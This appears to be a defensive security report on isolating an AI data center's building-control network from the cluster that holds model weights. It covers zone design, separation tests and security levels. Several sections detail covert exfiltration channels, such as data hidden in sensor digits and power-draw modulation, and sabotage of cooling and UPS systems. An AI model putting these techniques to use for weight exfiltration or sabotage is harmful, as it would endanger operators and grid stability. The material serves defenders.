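The Australian Signals Directorate distinguishes between physical separation (no shared equipment) and isolation (the ability to disconnect and keep working). CISA (2026) announced the Australian guide in July and described the purpose as maintaining essential operations during a major incident or crisis. CISA's wider program assumes that telecoms, the internet, vendors and upstream providers can't be trusted and that attackers already have a foothold in OT, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*.

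A data center is well suited to isolation because its basic control loops are local. A chiller, like the relays and CDU controllers described earlier, can do its basic job alone. It measures the temperature of the water leaving it and loads or unloads its compressor in response. A transfer switch can start a generator when the mains fails. None of this requires an internet connection or the vendor, and much of it continues even if the BMS stops.

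Controllers can keep operating safely without the building management system (BMS) only if they were designed to. Each one has to store its own settings and return to safe ones when it loses contact with the BMS. NIST calls this failing to a known state and suggests defining in advance how much lost communication should trigger it, so that a brief network fault doesn't cause a shutdown. The sensors a controller needs should be wired directly to it. Hidden dependencies are often mundane, such as a BMS that can't start without a license server in another city, or operator logins that rely on accounts on the office network.

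Without outside software, the campus mainly loses efficiency and early warning. The cooling plant may run its water colder than necessary or keep extra pumps going. On a 1,000 MW campus that uses 100 MW for cooling, losing an optimizer that saves 10% of that power would waste 240 megawatt-hours a day. At $50 per megawatt-hour, that is $12,000 a day, which the campus could afford for months. Losing the software that fits more servers within the same power limit may matter more, because staff might have to slow some computing to keep a safe margin.

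The value of early warning is harder to estimate. A vendor's analysts might spot a failing compressor bearing in vibration data weeks before it seizes. If the vendor's data feed is cut, staff have to review the trends themselves and inspect machines more often, and they will miss some faults. Spare chillers and pumps cover part of this risk, at least for a while.

The Australian guide recommends disconnecting in stages, with the trigger for each stage decided beforehand. Its example, for an imaginary electricity company, starts with remote workers and ends with complete isolation of the vital systems. An AI campus could follow this order:

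1. Close vendor access.
2. Disconnect the remote operations center's login, if it has one.
3. Stop readings from the facility network to the cluster, leaving the hardwired leak shutdown in place.
4. Stop all outgoing readings and run the campus from its own control room.

Stage 3 departs from the usual advice. The NCSC says a site may be able to keep flows through one-way gateways running during isolation, since outsiders can't use them to reach OT. That is sound when the threat comes from outside, but if staff suspect the intruder is already in the BMS, they should shut the gateway into the cluster first. The NCSC recognizes part of this problem when it suggests extra checks that incoming values fall within the expected range.

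Staff should keep a printed copy of the plan, because they may be unable to reach the server that holds the electronic copy once the networks are disconnected.

### One campus design, flow by flow

Consider an imaginary 1,000 MW campus with several halls of liquid-cooled racks, where a single company owns the building and the cluster. It expects attackers who may already control its BMS. The designers use these zones:

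- grid equipment, meaning the billing meter and the RTU;
- one zone for each power train and each cooling loop;
- facility supervision, with the BMS and power monitoring servers;
- an outer intermediate zone for vendors and outgoing readings;
- an inner intermediate zone in front of the cluster;
- the weight-bearing network.

The facility and weight-bearing networks have separate switches and fiber throughout. The two intermediate zones also share no equipment, so a vendor who breaks out of the jump host has no direct connection to the cluster.

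| Flow | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Billing meter to utility | The utility's own line | The utility needs no other data |
| RTU to grid operator | Separate line, with breaker positions wired to the RTU | An intruder on the grid company's network finds no path into the campus |
| Curtailment order to control room | Phone or separate screen | Staff have time to act, so no message has to enter the cluster |
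| Relays, UPS units and generators to power monitoring | Firewall that allows readings only | Staff can switch equipment from local panels |
| Chillers, pumps and CDUs to and from BMS | Firewall for each cooling loop, with a list of permitted commands | The BMS needs control, and a failure should stay within one loop |
| Rack PDUs to power monitoring | Facility network only | A PDU on both networks would bypass the boundary |
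| Readings to vendors and operations center | One-way gateway with a speed limit | Outsiders can watch but can't send commands |
| Vendor repairs | Jump host for chillers and generators, site visit for the BMS and boundary equipment | Access matches the harm that each machine could do |
| Software updates to facility equipment | Checked by staff and carried in by hand | Updates are too rare to justify a permanent connection |
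| Power and cooling readings to cluster | One-way gateway, then a filter in the inner zone | The cluster gets live data, and weights can't leave this way |
| Leak shutdown from cluster to BMS | Hardwired contacts | An on/off signal can't carry weights or malicious code |
| Coolant temperature requests from cluster | Removed | The BMS can respond to measured heat instead |
| Time | A separate satellite clock for each network | A shared clock would join them |

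Most crossings inside the facility network use ordinary firewalls. The designers accept that a capable intruder may get past some of them and cause an outage in part of the campus. Stronger barriers between every pump and its controller would slow repairs, and a slow repair can also cause an outage.

Only two paths join the facility network to the weight-bearing network, and neither allows a login. An intruder who controls the BMS can still send false numbers to the filter. To go further, they would have to find a flaw they could trigger with a number in a fixed format, and they would get no replies to show whether an attempt had worked. If they took over a machine in the cluster, they couldn't send the weights out through the facility network and would need another way out.

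The filter is therefore the most important piece of software in the design. Like the relay program for leak messages, it should run on its own machine and pass on only plain values, in this case to the power management software. The head nodes don't need these readings, because the leak signal has its own wires. For stronger protection, the gateway could check the format in hardware, as the NCSC recommends for a cross-domain solution.

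A company that rents its building has less control, because the landlord may run one BMS for several tenants and refuse to change it. The tenant should then treat the whole facility network as hostile and put the gateway, the filter and the contacts on its own side of the wall. The tenant may also have to accept less detailed readings. Before signing the lease, it should get written agreement that the landlord won't connect building equipment to anything inside the racks.

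People will eventually ask to restore some of the removed flows. The coolant temperature request is a likely candidate because it could save energy and NVIDIA's software supports it. It would need a data path from the cluster to the facility network, the same direction stolen weights would travel. The person responsible for the weights should decide whether to restore it, even if the savings would appear in the facility manager's budget.

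## Testing whether the separation holds

An operator who claims that "the networks are separate" should be able to say what would prove the claim wrong. Four narrower statements make that possible, because a single observation could disprove any of them:

1. No device on the facility network can open a connection to a head node or any other machine on the weight-bearing network.
2. No account, key or certificate works on both networks.
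3. Every outbound connection from the facility network is on the map.
4. If the campus loses every outside link, cooling stays stable.

The first statement has to allow for declared crossings. On the imaginary campus, it would end with "except numbers in the agreed format, sent through the gateway to the filter". It also has to cover more than head nodes. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the cluster's whole management plane, including the servers' BMCs, as a "Tier-0" network, the most privileged kind, so testers should try to reach the rest of that plane too. The last statement needs numerical limits, such as a coolant temperature within 2°C of its setting for 72 hours at normal load.

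The tests below run roughly from the least disruptive to the most, so that staff can fix simple faults before they risk an outage.

| Test | Statements it can disprove | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration and cable review | 1, 2 and 3 | Dated exports of rules, routes and accounts, and a signed list of every cable and port |
| Reachability tests from both sides | 1 and 3 | Traffic recordings from both ends of each attempt |
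| Exercise from a compromised BMS workstation | 1, 2 and 3 | A timeline of the testers' actions and the defenders' alerts |
| Disconnection drill | 3 and 4 | Temperature records, and a list of what stopped and what kept transmitting |
| Repeat after a contractor's change | Whichever the change could affect | Differences from the previous results |

### Configuration and cable review

One engineer from each team compares the connection map with the actual settings and cables. Software can use exported firewall rules and routing tables to work out whether a permitted path exists between two addresses, without sending any traffic. The engineers should also ask the building contractor for the design documents. ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, refers to two useful ones in *Guideline 13-2024* (2024): a project-specific system architecture and a "BAS Infrastructure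 and cybersecurity plan" (BAS stands for building automation system).

No hardware key should be used on both networks, which the engineers can check by comparing serial numbers. Reused passwords are harder to detect, because comparing lists of account names won't reveal an engineer who uses one password for two accounts. The engineers should also confirm that neither network trusts certificates issued by the other, then create a test account on each network and try to log in to the other with it.

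### Reachability tests from both sides

A tester plugs a laptop into each part of the facility network and tries to connect to a list of machines in the cluster. A missing reply doesn't prove the path is closed, because a message may arrive even if the reply can't get back, so a colleague records traffic at the cluster end. The tester should first contact a machine the laptop is allowed to reach, in case the laptop has a faulty cable.

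To test the reverse direction, the tester can target a second test laptop on the facility network instead of the live controllers. The tester should also try to reach a company-owned server on the internet from each part of the facility network. These tests will not find a modem inside a chiller cabinet, so someone still has to search for one physically.

Testers can check the limits on outgoing data with a file of random numbers in place of real weights. If the gateway to vendors is limited to one megabit per second, a one-gigabyte file should take at least two hours and 13 minutes to get through. If it arrives sooner, the limit isn't working. The format check should reject the file, so testers should also try disguising it as temperature readings.

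### Why scanning can upset live controllers

An active scan sends a machine many connection attempts, some deliberately malformed, to find out which services it runs. An ordinary server ignores most of them, but a small controller may accept only a few connections at a time, so a scanner can lock out the BMS. A malformed message may also crash the controller. One of the Trane flaws described earlier lets anyone on the network crash a controller this way without logging in.

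Scanning a serial Modbus line can delay the BMS's own readings, because the gateway usually passes on one request at a time. If a scanner tries all 247 possible addresses and each unused one takes a second to time out, the BMS could wait about four minutes for its next reading. Some scanning tools also write test values, which could change a pump's speed if they reach its controller.

The best time for aggressive scanning is during commissioning, before the servers arrive, when contractors use heaters to imitate the servers' load and a crashed controller only needs a restart. Developers often build large campuses one hall at a time, so there may be more than one chance to do this. The *Open Standard* from ACE IoT Solutions, a building-data company, already includes cybersecurity controls for OT networks among the things to validate at commissioning. An owner could add the first three statements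 to the contract and withhold the final payment until the building passes.

In a working hall, staff can scan a spare controller on a bench instead. The result should hold for other units of the same model with the same firmware and settings. A replica of the BMS server with simulated controllers is better for testing attacks, but it won't reproduce the real cabling or the timing of a busy serial line. If someone has to query live equipment, they should read slowly from one standby unit at a time, with an operator at the local panel.

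### An exercise from a compromised BMS workstation

The previous tests check only for paths that someone thought of, so skilled testers look for others in an authorized exercise. They start with control of a BMS workstation and try to read a harmless marker file on the network that holds the model weights. In a second round, they also get administrator rights on the facility firewall, because the attacker the campus is defending against may have them.

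The owners of both networks should approve the rules in writing. Testers may search the workstation for saved passwords and follow connections to other servers, but they may not send commands to running equipment. They try risky attacks on the replica first. A facility operator stays on call and can stop the exercise at any time.

If a test team fails to reach the marker file, that is only weak evidence that the separation would hold against a state attacker. In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for protecting frontier models against operations comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. Five testers working for four weeks put in about 0.4 person-years, so one year of such an operation would involve about 2,500 times as much work.

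The operator can partly make up for this by giving the testers what a state would spend those years obtaining, such as the filter's source code. If the testers get stuck at the filter, staff can give them control of it and see whether the next barrier holds. The test report should state how far the testers got without help and how long the defenders took to notice them.

### The disconnection drill

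In a drill, staff follow the campus's isolation plan stage by stage until every outside link is unplugged, while the cooling keeps running. The first drill should be held in mild weather in a partly loaded hall, and the operator should reconnect if the temperature reaches an agreed limit. A later drill has to be held in summer, when the chillers have less spare capacity.

The drill is also an easy way to find hidden connections. While the links are down, someone should phone each equipment vendor and ask whether it can still see live readings. If the chiller manufacturer can, the site has an undocumented modem.

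A 72-hour drill will miss problems with a license that the software checks once a month. Staff can look for such problems on the replica by disconnecting it and moving its clock forward 90 days. They should also watch the reconnection, since queued updates or old commands may arrive all at once.

### Repeating the tests after contractor changes

As an invented example, suppose each contractor visit has a 1% chance of leaving a path that bypasses the boundary, and a campus has 200 visits a year. The chance that at least one path appears during the year is about 87%. If staff tested only once a year, a path would stay open for about six months on average.

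The full exercise can be annual, with an extra one after any redesign of the boundary, because running it after every contractor visit would be excessive. On the day of each visit, staff can check the cables and settings that the contractor touched, then repeat the reachability tests from that part of the network. Emergency repairs need the same check, even if it has to wait until the next morning. A small test machine on each part of the facility network can also try to reach the cluster every hour and raise an alarm if it succeeds.

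### What assessments of building systems find

Kroll's *OT Security Lessons from the Trenches* (2025) describes weaknesses the consultancy found when assessing building controls. Kroll often found factory passwords still in use and vendor access without strong password rules. In several cases, manufacturers no longer supported the devices. Kroll also found workstations without security software or proper backups, and says most installations lacked central logging and security monitoring.

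Kroll's experience is useful, but it doesn't show how common the weaknesses are, because Kroll doesn't give the number of sites or how often each weakness appeared. Kroll also sells OT security services, and its clients may be unusual, since they had decided to have their building controls assessed.

Kroll's list of weaknesses suggests that an intruder could often take over a BMS workstation, so the workstation is a realistic starting point for the exercise. But none of the weaknesses is a connection between a building network and a company's computing systems, so the list is little evidence of how often the intruder could get further.

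If the BMS logs nothing, the exercise timeline will contain only the testers' record of events, so staff should fix the logging before the exercise. Kroll recommends passive network monitoring tools for this.

Kroll recommends keeping control of network segmentation inside the OT environment. That is sensible for a firewall between two cooling loops, but an assessor shouldn't apply this part of Kroll's advice to the boundary around the weights. The cluster team should control the rules there, at the edge of the cluster.

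### Criteria for an assessor

RAND (2024) defines five security levels for organizations that hold model weights. A system at level 3 (SL3) can probably stop criminal groups and insiders, and one at SL4 most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. SL5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues turns SL5 into specific requirements, starting with those that take years to prepare. These are the provisions closest to facility systems:

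| Source | Exact words | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL3 | Supply chain security has to cover everything, "be it software, hardware, or the air conditioners" | What counts as securing an air conditioner's network connection |
| RAND, SL3 | "Penetration testing of physical access and facility security" | Whether the tests include the BMS or only doors and guards |
| RAND, SL4 | "Manual weight exfiltration attempts" | Whether testers have to try the facility network |
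| Thiergart and colleagues | "All utility penetrations (HVAC, power, fire suppression) must maintain perimeter integrity" | What may travel along the control cables |
| Thiergart and colleagues, open questions | "Shared infrastructure isolation (power, cooling, fire suppression) between distributed Red Zones" | The whole question |

RAND's summary tables for SL3 to SL5 don't mention a BMS, a UPS or a grid link. RAND's Appendix B describes the measures in more detail, so an assessor should check there before deciding that a measure doesn't apply.

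The tables also call for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An assessor can count the barriers between the BMS workstation and the weights, but should count two firewalls as one layer if the same password opens both.

In the SL5 draft, a Red Zone is a hardened area where protected information may be stored or processed, and a Black Zone has "no network path to SL5-protected information". A BMS with a network path to a head node would therefore have to be inside a Red Zone, where nobody may work alone and a vendor's engineer needs a constant escort. CDUs usually stand near the racks, so they may already be inside one. The draft bans wireless devices in Red Zones, so a CDU with a built-in cellular modem would not be allowed there.

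It is less clear whether the imaginary campus would pass. Its one-way gateway carries live readings into the cluster, but the draft prohibits external network connections. The draft makes an exception for outside data that has been held in a separate staging area and screened, but it doesn't say whether a filter that checks readings within a second would qualify. The operator should ask the task force before building the gateway.

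The draft requires exfiltration tests but leaves their frequency to the organization. It also lets a company's own security chief accredit the site, though it lists as an open question whether that gives meaningful assurance. For red-teaming at SL3, RAND recommends an elite external team with access to the design and code, which seems the minimum here too.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic about sites built only to run trained models. It describes a design with one-way gateways that, according to the paper, is possible with proven technology. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which would be hard to accept on a campus that trains new models.

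IEC 62443 is more useful inside the facility network, where an assessor can compare each zone's actual protection with its target level. Its levels are easy to confuse with RAND's because both are abbreviated SL. Certifying equipment to IEC's level 3 does not satisfy RAND's SL3, which covers a whole organization.

General security certificates are poor substitutes for any of these tests. The Foundation for American Innovation reviewed widely used standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, and concluded that they weren't designed for AI training. A landlord's SOC 2 report may be accurate and still not show whether a network path connects the chillers to a head node. A dedicated standard may come later, since Guo and Tomlinson describe a security framework for the entire AI data center as an ongoing effort.

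### What AI developers have published

Public information about developers' security is mostly too general to show whether a particular campus's BMS can reach its head nodes. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker introduces RAND's levels and then gives her own estimate because the information is "not publicly stated anywhere". She also says that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, where a boundary around the facility network would not protect them.

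The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practices at frontier AI organizations don't reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, for contributing to the draft standard, but they note that being acknowledged doesn't imply endorsement. The contributions also aren't evidence that either company has built what the draft describes.

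A developer could publish much more without helping an attacker. For each campus, it could give the date of the last exercise, who carried it out, what access the testers started with, and which of the four statements failed. It could leave out network addresses and product names, and wait to publish until staff had fixed any open path.

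## What separation does not prevent

A campus could pass all of these tests and still leak information through its facility network, which measures the power its servers draw and the heat they give off. An intruder could also set training back by days without ever accessing the weights.

### Data hidden in readings and power use

An intruder who controls the cluster can hide data in anything the cluster is allowed to send, most easily in the last digits of a number. If a rack reports a power draw of 118.4372 kilowatts, the 118 has to be believable, but nobody will notice if the last three digits encode something else. A filter that checks only for a sensible range would let the reading through.

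Removing the data path makes it harder to get information out of the servers but doesn't prevent it. Malware on the servers can raise and lower their workload in a pattern, which the facility's meters will record. The ordinary readings then carry the pattern to the building management system, and possibly on to vendors and a remote operations center.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that malware could hold each of 6,000 racks at one of 16 power levels for two seconds at a time. Each setting would encode four bits, so anyone who could read the rack meters would receive 12,000 bits a second, even with no cable joining the two networks. In practice, noise would cut this rate a lot. The power swings would slow the cluster's work and look odd to anyone watching the meters.

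### How long a terabyte would take

These times are for one terabyte of weights, or eight trillion bits. They assume that the intruder controls every bit and that none gets lost.

| Path | Bits per second | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Open 1 Gbit/s link | 1,000,000,000 | 2.2 hours |
| Three 8-byte values for each of 6,000 racks, every second | 1,152,000 | 80 days |
| The same values, every 100 seconds | 11,520 | 22 years |
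| The same values cut to one bit each, every 100 seconds | 180 | 1,400 years |
| Twenty 4-byte grid readings, every two seconds | 320 | 790 years |

A thief could shorten all of these by compressing the weights. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight would halve them.

The three values per rack are the tray alarm and the two isolation requests that the cluster sends to the BMS. The 22-year figure depends on a rate limit that NVIDIA's design doesn't provide. NVIDIA calls its 100-second schedule "a floor, not a ceiling" and wants changes published immediately. A compromised cluster could therefore send many updates a second unless a relay or gateway outside the cluster limits the rate.

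The format of the messages matters as much as their rate. Each of the three values means only yes or no, so it needs just one bit, and a thief could hide stolen data in the other 63. NVIDIA's messages are in JSON, a text format that sets no maximum length for a number, and each includes a timestamp whose last digits the sender can choose. The relay program described earlier can remove this spare capacity if it also adds its own timestamp and sends its messages on a fixed schedule, since the time a message arrives can also carry data. Urgent isolation requests would need an exception to the schedule, but a thief can't use them unnoticed because every "yes" shuts down a rack.

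None of these limits protects a small secret such as a 256-bit encryption key, which fits into a single update on any path in the table. Even if the campus sent out only the one-minute average power of each of ten halls, rounded to the nearest 1% of full power, the readings could carry about 67 bits a minute. That is enough to send the key in four minutes, although the weights would take more than 200,000 years.

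Someone who steals a key can use it to decrypt weights obtained another way, perhaps from an off-site backup. Changing the key afterwards doesn't protect a copy the thief already has. The better defense is to keep keys inside a hardware security module, a device that uses a key without releasing it, and to make login credentials expire quickly.

### Experiments with power lines and heat

Researchers have built such channels in the lab. All the experiments here start with malware already on the isolated computer, so they test whether messages can cross the gap, not whether an attacker can break in.

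In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) sent data over a computer's power line by varying its workload, and read the data by measuring the current with a sensor clamped around the line. With the sensor on the computer's own cable, a desktop PC sent 1,000 bits a second without errors and a server sent 100. With the sensor at the building's main electrical panel, the PC sent only 10 bits a second, and 4.2% of them were wrong. Guri and colleagues didn't report a server test at the panel.

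In *HVACKer*, Mirsky, Guri and Elovici (2017) used an air conditioner to send messages to a PC three meters away in a small office. The PC detected the temperature changes with its built-in sensor. In *BitWhisper* (Guri, 2015), two PCs standing side by side exchanged data by warming each other.

| Experiment | Distance | Rate | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guri and colleagues, PC | Sensor on its power cable | 1,000 bits a second | 0.3 seconds |
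| Guri and colleagues, server | Sensor on its power cable | 100 bits a second | 3 seconds |
| Guri and colleagues, PC | Sensor at the main electrical panel | 10 bits a second | 26 seconds |
| Mirsky and colleagues | 3 m | 40 bits an hour, inbound only | 6.4 hours |
| Guri | Up to 40 cm | 1 to 8 bits an hour | 32 hours or more |

The times for leaking a key are the key's size divided by the data rate, ignoring error correction. They agree with *BeatCoin* (2018), a paper on cryptocurrency wallets, which estimates that a private key could leak over power lines in seconds or minutes. At the fastest rate in the table, leaking a terabyte would take about 250 years.

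The power-line method is harder to use in a data hall than in the lab, which had a few PCs, some network equipment and a television. Thousands of servers add noise, and a UPS that converts the power to direct current and back would probably block such a fast signal. Ordinary power filters help less because, according to Guri and colleagues, most of them work at higher frequencies than this signal. They also say that detecting the signal by monitoring the line may be unreliable. Controlling access to the cables is therefore worthwhile, especially between the UPS and the racks.

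The air conditioning experiment suggests that an intruder in the BMS could signal to malware in the cluster by changing the coolant temperature. At 40 bits an hour, the intruder could send about one short command. Mirsky and colleagues needed almost three and a half hours to send a 134-bit message. They also note that server rooms stay at a steady temperature, so repeated changes would be easier to notice there than in an office. If a campus sends cooling readings to its cluster, an intruder can send commands much faster through those readings, so the temperature channel matters only where no readings are sent. For the two PCs, the remedy is to keep facility computers out of the racks that hold head nodes.

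### What load data reveals about training

Load data can hint at whether a site is training a model or serving users, even if nobody has tampered with the cluster. In a large training run, thousands of processors compute together and then exchange results together, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), which presents a dataset of GPU power recordings, cites industry reports of these synchronized swings. Serving users produces a less regular load. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) models each GPU as moving between a power-hungry phase that processes the prompt, a lower-power phase that writes the answer, and an idle state.

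*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied whether an inspector could use the rhythm to catch undeclared training with one meter on a site's supply. In simulations where the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second and was no better than chance at one every two seconds.

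A competitor or a foreign state could use the same method, so a campus can use these thresholds to decide what to share. Grid readings taken every two seconds are too slow for the method, and so are most BMS readings, since NVIDIA recommends publishing them every one or two seconds. But NERC wants transmission owners to install recorders that run continuously and capture more detail during disturbances, and these could easily be fast enough.

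An intruder with access to the BMS might also get around the threshold by combining readings from many meters. Kimpson and colleagues tested a single meter, but a BMS reads thousands of rack meters at slightly different moments. Because the racks' power draw rises and falls together, the combined readings might work as one faster series. This is a guess, and the method would fail if each meter averaged over a full second.

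The simulated results need checking on a real site because the researchers built their own model of inference and haven't compared it with measurements. They also acknowledge that other repetitive work can look like training. Of the eight ways to hide training that they tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step defeated the method. The strongest version went undetected for a full day in only 13% of runs and, in a small test, needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

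A battery between the servers and the meter could hide the rhythm of training without slowing it, if the battery absorbed each swing in power. The campus would pay for the battery and its wear, though it might want one anyway to steady its load for the grid. Infrequent meter readings would still show roughly how large the site's load is and when a long run starts or stops. The utility may already know much of this, because NERC wants grid companies to ask whether a site does AI training.

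Measurements closer to the processors reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 GPU and took ten million readings a second. They could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings, even for AI models not used to train their classifier. *Energon* (2025) reports that power recordings from another data-center GPU, the A40, differ visibly between models of different sizes.

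Gargiulo and Kulp also cite earlier research that recovered the design of neural networks, and even weights, from physical signals. Facility readings are far too sparse for that. The limits on a deliberate leak also apply to anything an outsider might deduce from the readings, so twenty grid readings every two seconds would take at least 790 years to reveal a terabyte.

### How long racks can run without coolant

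An intruder who controls the BMS may be able to stop the cooling without touching the cluster. The time before the processors overheat depends on how much material is available to absorb their heat. A rough formula is:

time in seconds = heat capacity (kilojoules per °C) × allowed rise (°C) ÷ heat (kilowatts)

One liter of water absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules per degree. The quantities in this table are assumptions for three different failures, so the times are estimates.

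| What stops | Heat | What absorbs it | Allowed rise | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow through the cold plates | 1.2 kW from one processor | The plate and the coolant inside it, 0.8 kJ per °C | 30°C | 20 seconds |
| The outer loop, while the CDU keeps pumping | 1,000 kW from a row | 500 liters in the inner loop | 20°C | 42 seconds |
| The chillers, while all pumps keep running | 10,000 kW from a hall | 100,000 liters in pipes and a storage tank | 10°C | 7 minutes |

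TrendAI warns that overheating follows a cooling failure within minutes, and that timing fits a chiller failure. If the pumps stop, staff probably have less than a minute, which is too little time to read an alarm, work out the cause and walk to a panel, so automatic protection has to respond. An operator can measure the real times at commissioning by stopping the pumps for one test rack while someone stands ready to cut its power.

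Processors normally slow down when they get too hot and switch off if the temperature keeps rising. Guri describes similar protection in ordinary PCs and notes that the shutdown temperature can be changed on many motherboards. Operators should ask their server manufacturer whether an administrator can raise or disable that limit. If an administrator can, an intruder with control of both the BMS and the cluster could remove the protection before stopping the pumps, although a fixed limit in the processor's own hardware would still work.

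With working protection, a stopped pump is more likely to crash a training job than to destroy processors. Other equipment may be easier to damage. A pump can overheat if it runs against closed valves, a chiller's compressor wears quickly if someone keeps restarting it, and a generator can break if a breaker connects it to the grid while the two are out of step. Engineers have long guarded against these faults with simple devices such as relief valves, restart timers and relays that block a badly timed connection. These devices protect against an intruder only if nobody can change their settings over the network.

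### False leak alarms, altered settings and UPS shutdowns

A false leak alarm can easily stop a rack because the response is supposed to be automatic. If the rack is part of a large training job, the whole job may stop with it. Suppose the job uses the whole campus, saves its progress every 30 minutes and takes 30 minutes to restart. Each false alarm would then lose an average of 15 minutes of work plus the restart time, or 0.75 campus-hours. Six alarms spread over a day would lose 4.5 campus-hours.

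An intruder could also close a rack's coolant valves and leave its power on. A hardwired interlock can prevent this by opening the breaker whenever the valves close or the flow stops. The BMS should be able to read the interlock's state but not override it.

Small changes to settings could waste more computing time than false alarms because nobody may notice them. Kimpson and colleagues cite reports that every training step waits for the slowest GPU, that overheating and other faults can slow a job by tens of percent, and that ordinary daily temperature changes shift its speed by 1–2%. If an intruder warmed the coolant for one row just enough to slow the job by 2%, operators might therefore attribute the slowdown to hot weather. Over a 90-day run, the slowdown would waste about 43 campus-hours, as much as 58 false alarms would.

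Limits in the CDU's controller would stop a large change but probably allow this one. To catch it, staff can compare the coolant temperature with an independent thermometer and with the processors' temperature readings. They should also look for rows that are consistently warmer than their neighbors.

Turning off the UPS output is the most direct of these attacks. The servers stop at once without saving their progress, and the batteries can't power them because the intruder has disconnected them. The loss could be much greater than 0.75 campus-hours, since staff have to find out what happened before they can trust the UPS again. Some hardware also tends to fail when it restarts. If a campus had 6,000 racks of 72 GPUs and one GPU in a thousand failed to restart, staff would have to find and replace 432 GPUs.

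Where the equipment allows it, staff can cheaply fix the UPS by disabling its remote shutdown command or connecting its network card so that the card can only report status. The two power trains, which already need separate zones, should also have separate administrator accounts.

### Dropping a campus's load on purpose

The accidental loss of about 1,500 MW of data center load in 2024 left the grid with a surplus of power, which raised its frequency. An intruder who could open breakers at several campuses might disconnect more load, and could choose a time when the grid was already under strain.

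Generators respond to a rise in frequency by automatically reducing their output. Under a common setting called 5% droop, a generator goes from full output to none if the frequency rises by 5%, which is 3 Hz on a 60 Hz grid. If 60,000 MW of generators all used this setting, losing 1,000 MW of load would raise the frequency by 0.05 Hz, and losing 5,000 MW would raise it by 0.25 Hz. The rise would be larger on a real grid because some generators don't respond. The bigger danger may be that high voltage near the lost load makes generators there disconnect to protect themselves, which could turn the surplus into a shortage.

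The generators' controls, the grid's voltage equipment and the operator's reserves limit this harm without help from the campus. Most act on their own measurements, so an intruder on the facility network can't turn those off. The load-loss studies that NERC wants from grid planners also cover reductions that customers start. NERC's alert doesn't discuss attackers, but a plan for losing 2,000 MW is also useful if an attacker causes the loss. Another NERC action, which aims to keep load connected during ordinary faults, excludes reductions that customers start.

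Separating the two networks does little to prevent this drop, since an intruder in the cluster or a software crash can also cause it by stopping a training job. Batteries can soften the drop by absorbing power for a few minutes while generators adjust. To turn a sudden loss of 1,000 MW into a steady five-minute decline, they would have to start charging at 1,000 MW and absorb about 42 MWh in total. Most sites would probably smooth only part of the drop.

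A hardwired timer on the breakers could limit remote commands to disconnecting one block of load per minute. The timer should delay only commands, not protection relays, because breakers must still trip immediately for an electrical fault. Staff should also reconnect the load in stages, because the sudden return of 1,000 MW can be as disruptive as its loss. Keeping each campus's administrator accounts separate also makes a coordinated drop in load across campuses much harder.

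### How these harms compare with theft

The likelihoods in this table are judgments about a campus that has built and tested the separation described earlier. Each is relative to the likelihood that someone steals the full weights through the facility network.

| Harm | What the intruder needs | Likelihood compared with theft | Main defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power or cooling outage | Control of one BMS, UPS or breaker controller | Much higher | Hardwired limits and manual control |
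| Slower training through altered settings | Control of the BMS | Higher | Limits in local controllers and independent sensors |
| Outsiders learning about training runs | Fast meter readings | Higher | Slower, averaged readings, or a battery |
| Serious equipment damage | Control of the equipment and a way past its protection | Somewhat higher | Protection that nobody can change over the network |
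| Coordinated load drop | Control at several campuses | Uncertain | Separate accounts, timers and the grid's own protection |
| Leak of an encryption key | Access to the key in the cluster and someone to receive the signal | Somewhat higher | Keys that never leave a hardware module |

Model theft is less likely than an outage on such a campus, but it is harder to undo, since staff can restart a pump or replace a processor but can't recall a copied model. This is a good reason to spend the most on the boundary around the weights, though a company that spent everything there would leave its training runs exposed to anyone who could access a chiller's controls.

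The cheapest protection against most of the other harms is the ability to run the equipment by hand. Each CDU, chiller and UPS needs a local switch that makes it ignore network commands and hold a safe fixed setting. The switch has to work electrically, because an intruder who controls the software could make it ignore a button on a screen. With pumps at a fixed speed, the campus would waste some power, but staff could keep the servers cool while they removed the intruder from the BMS.
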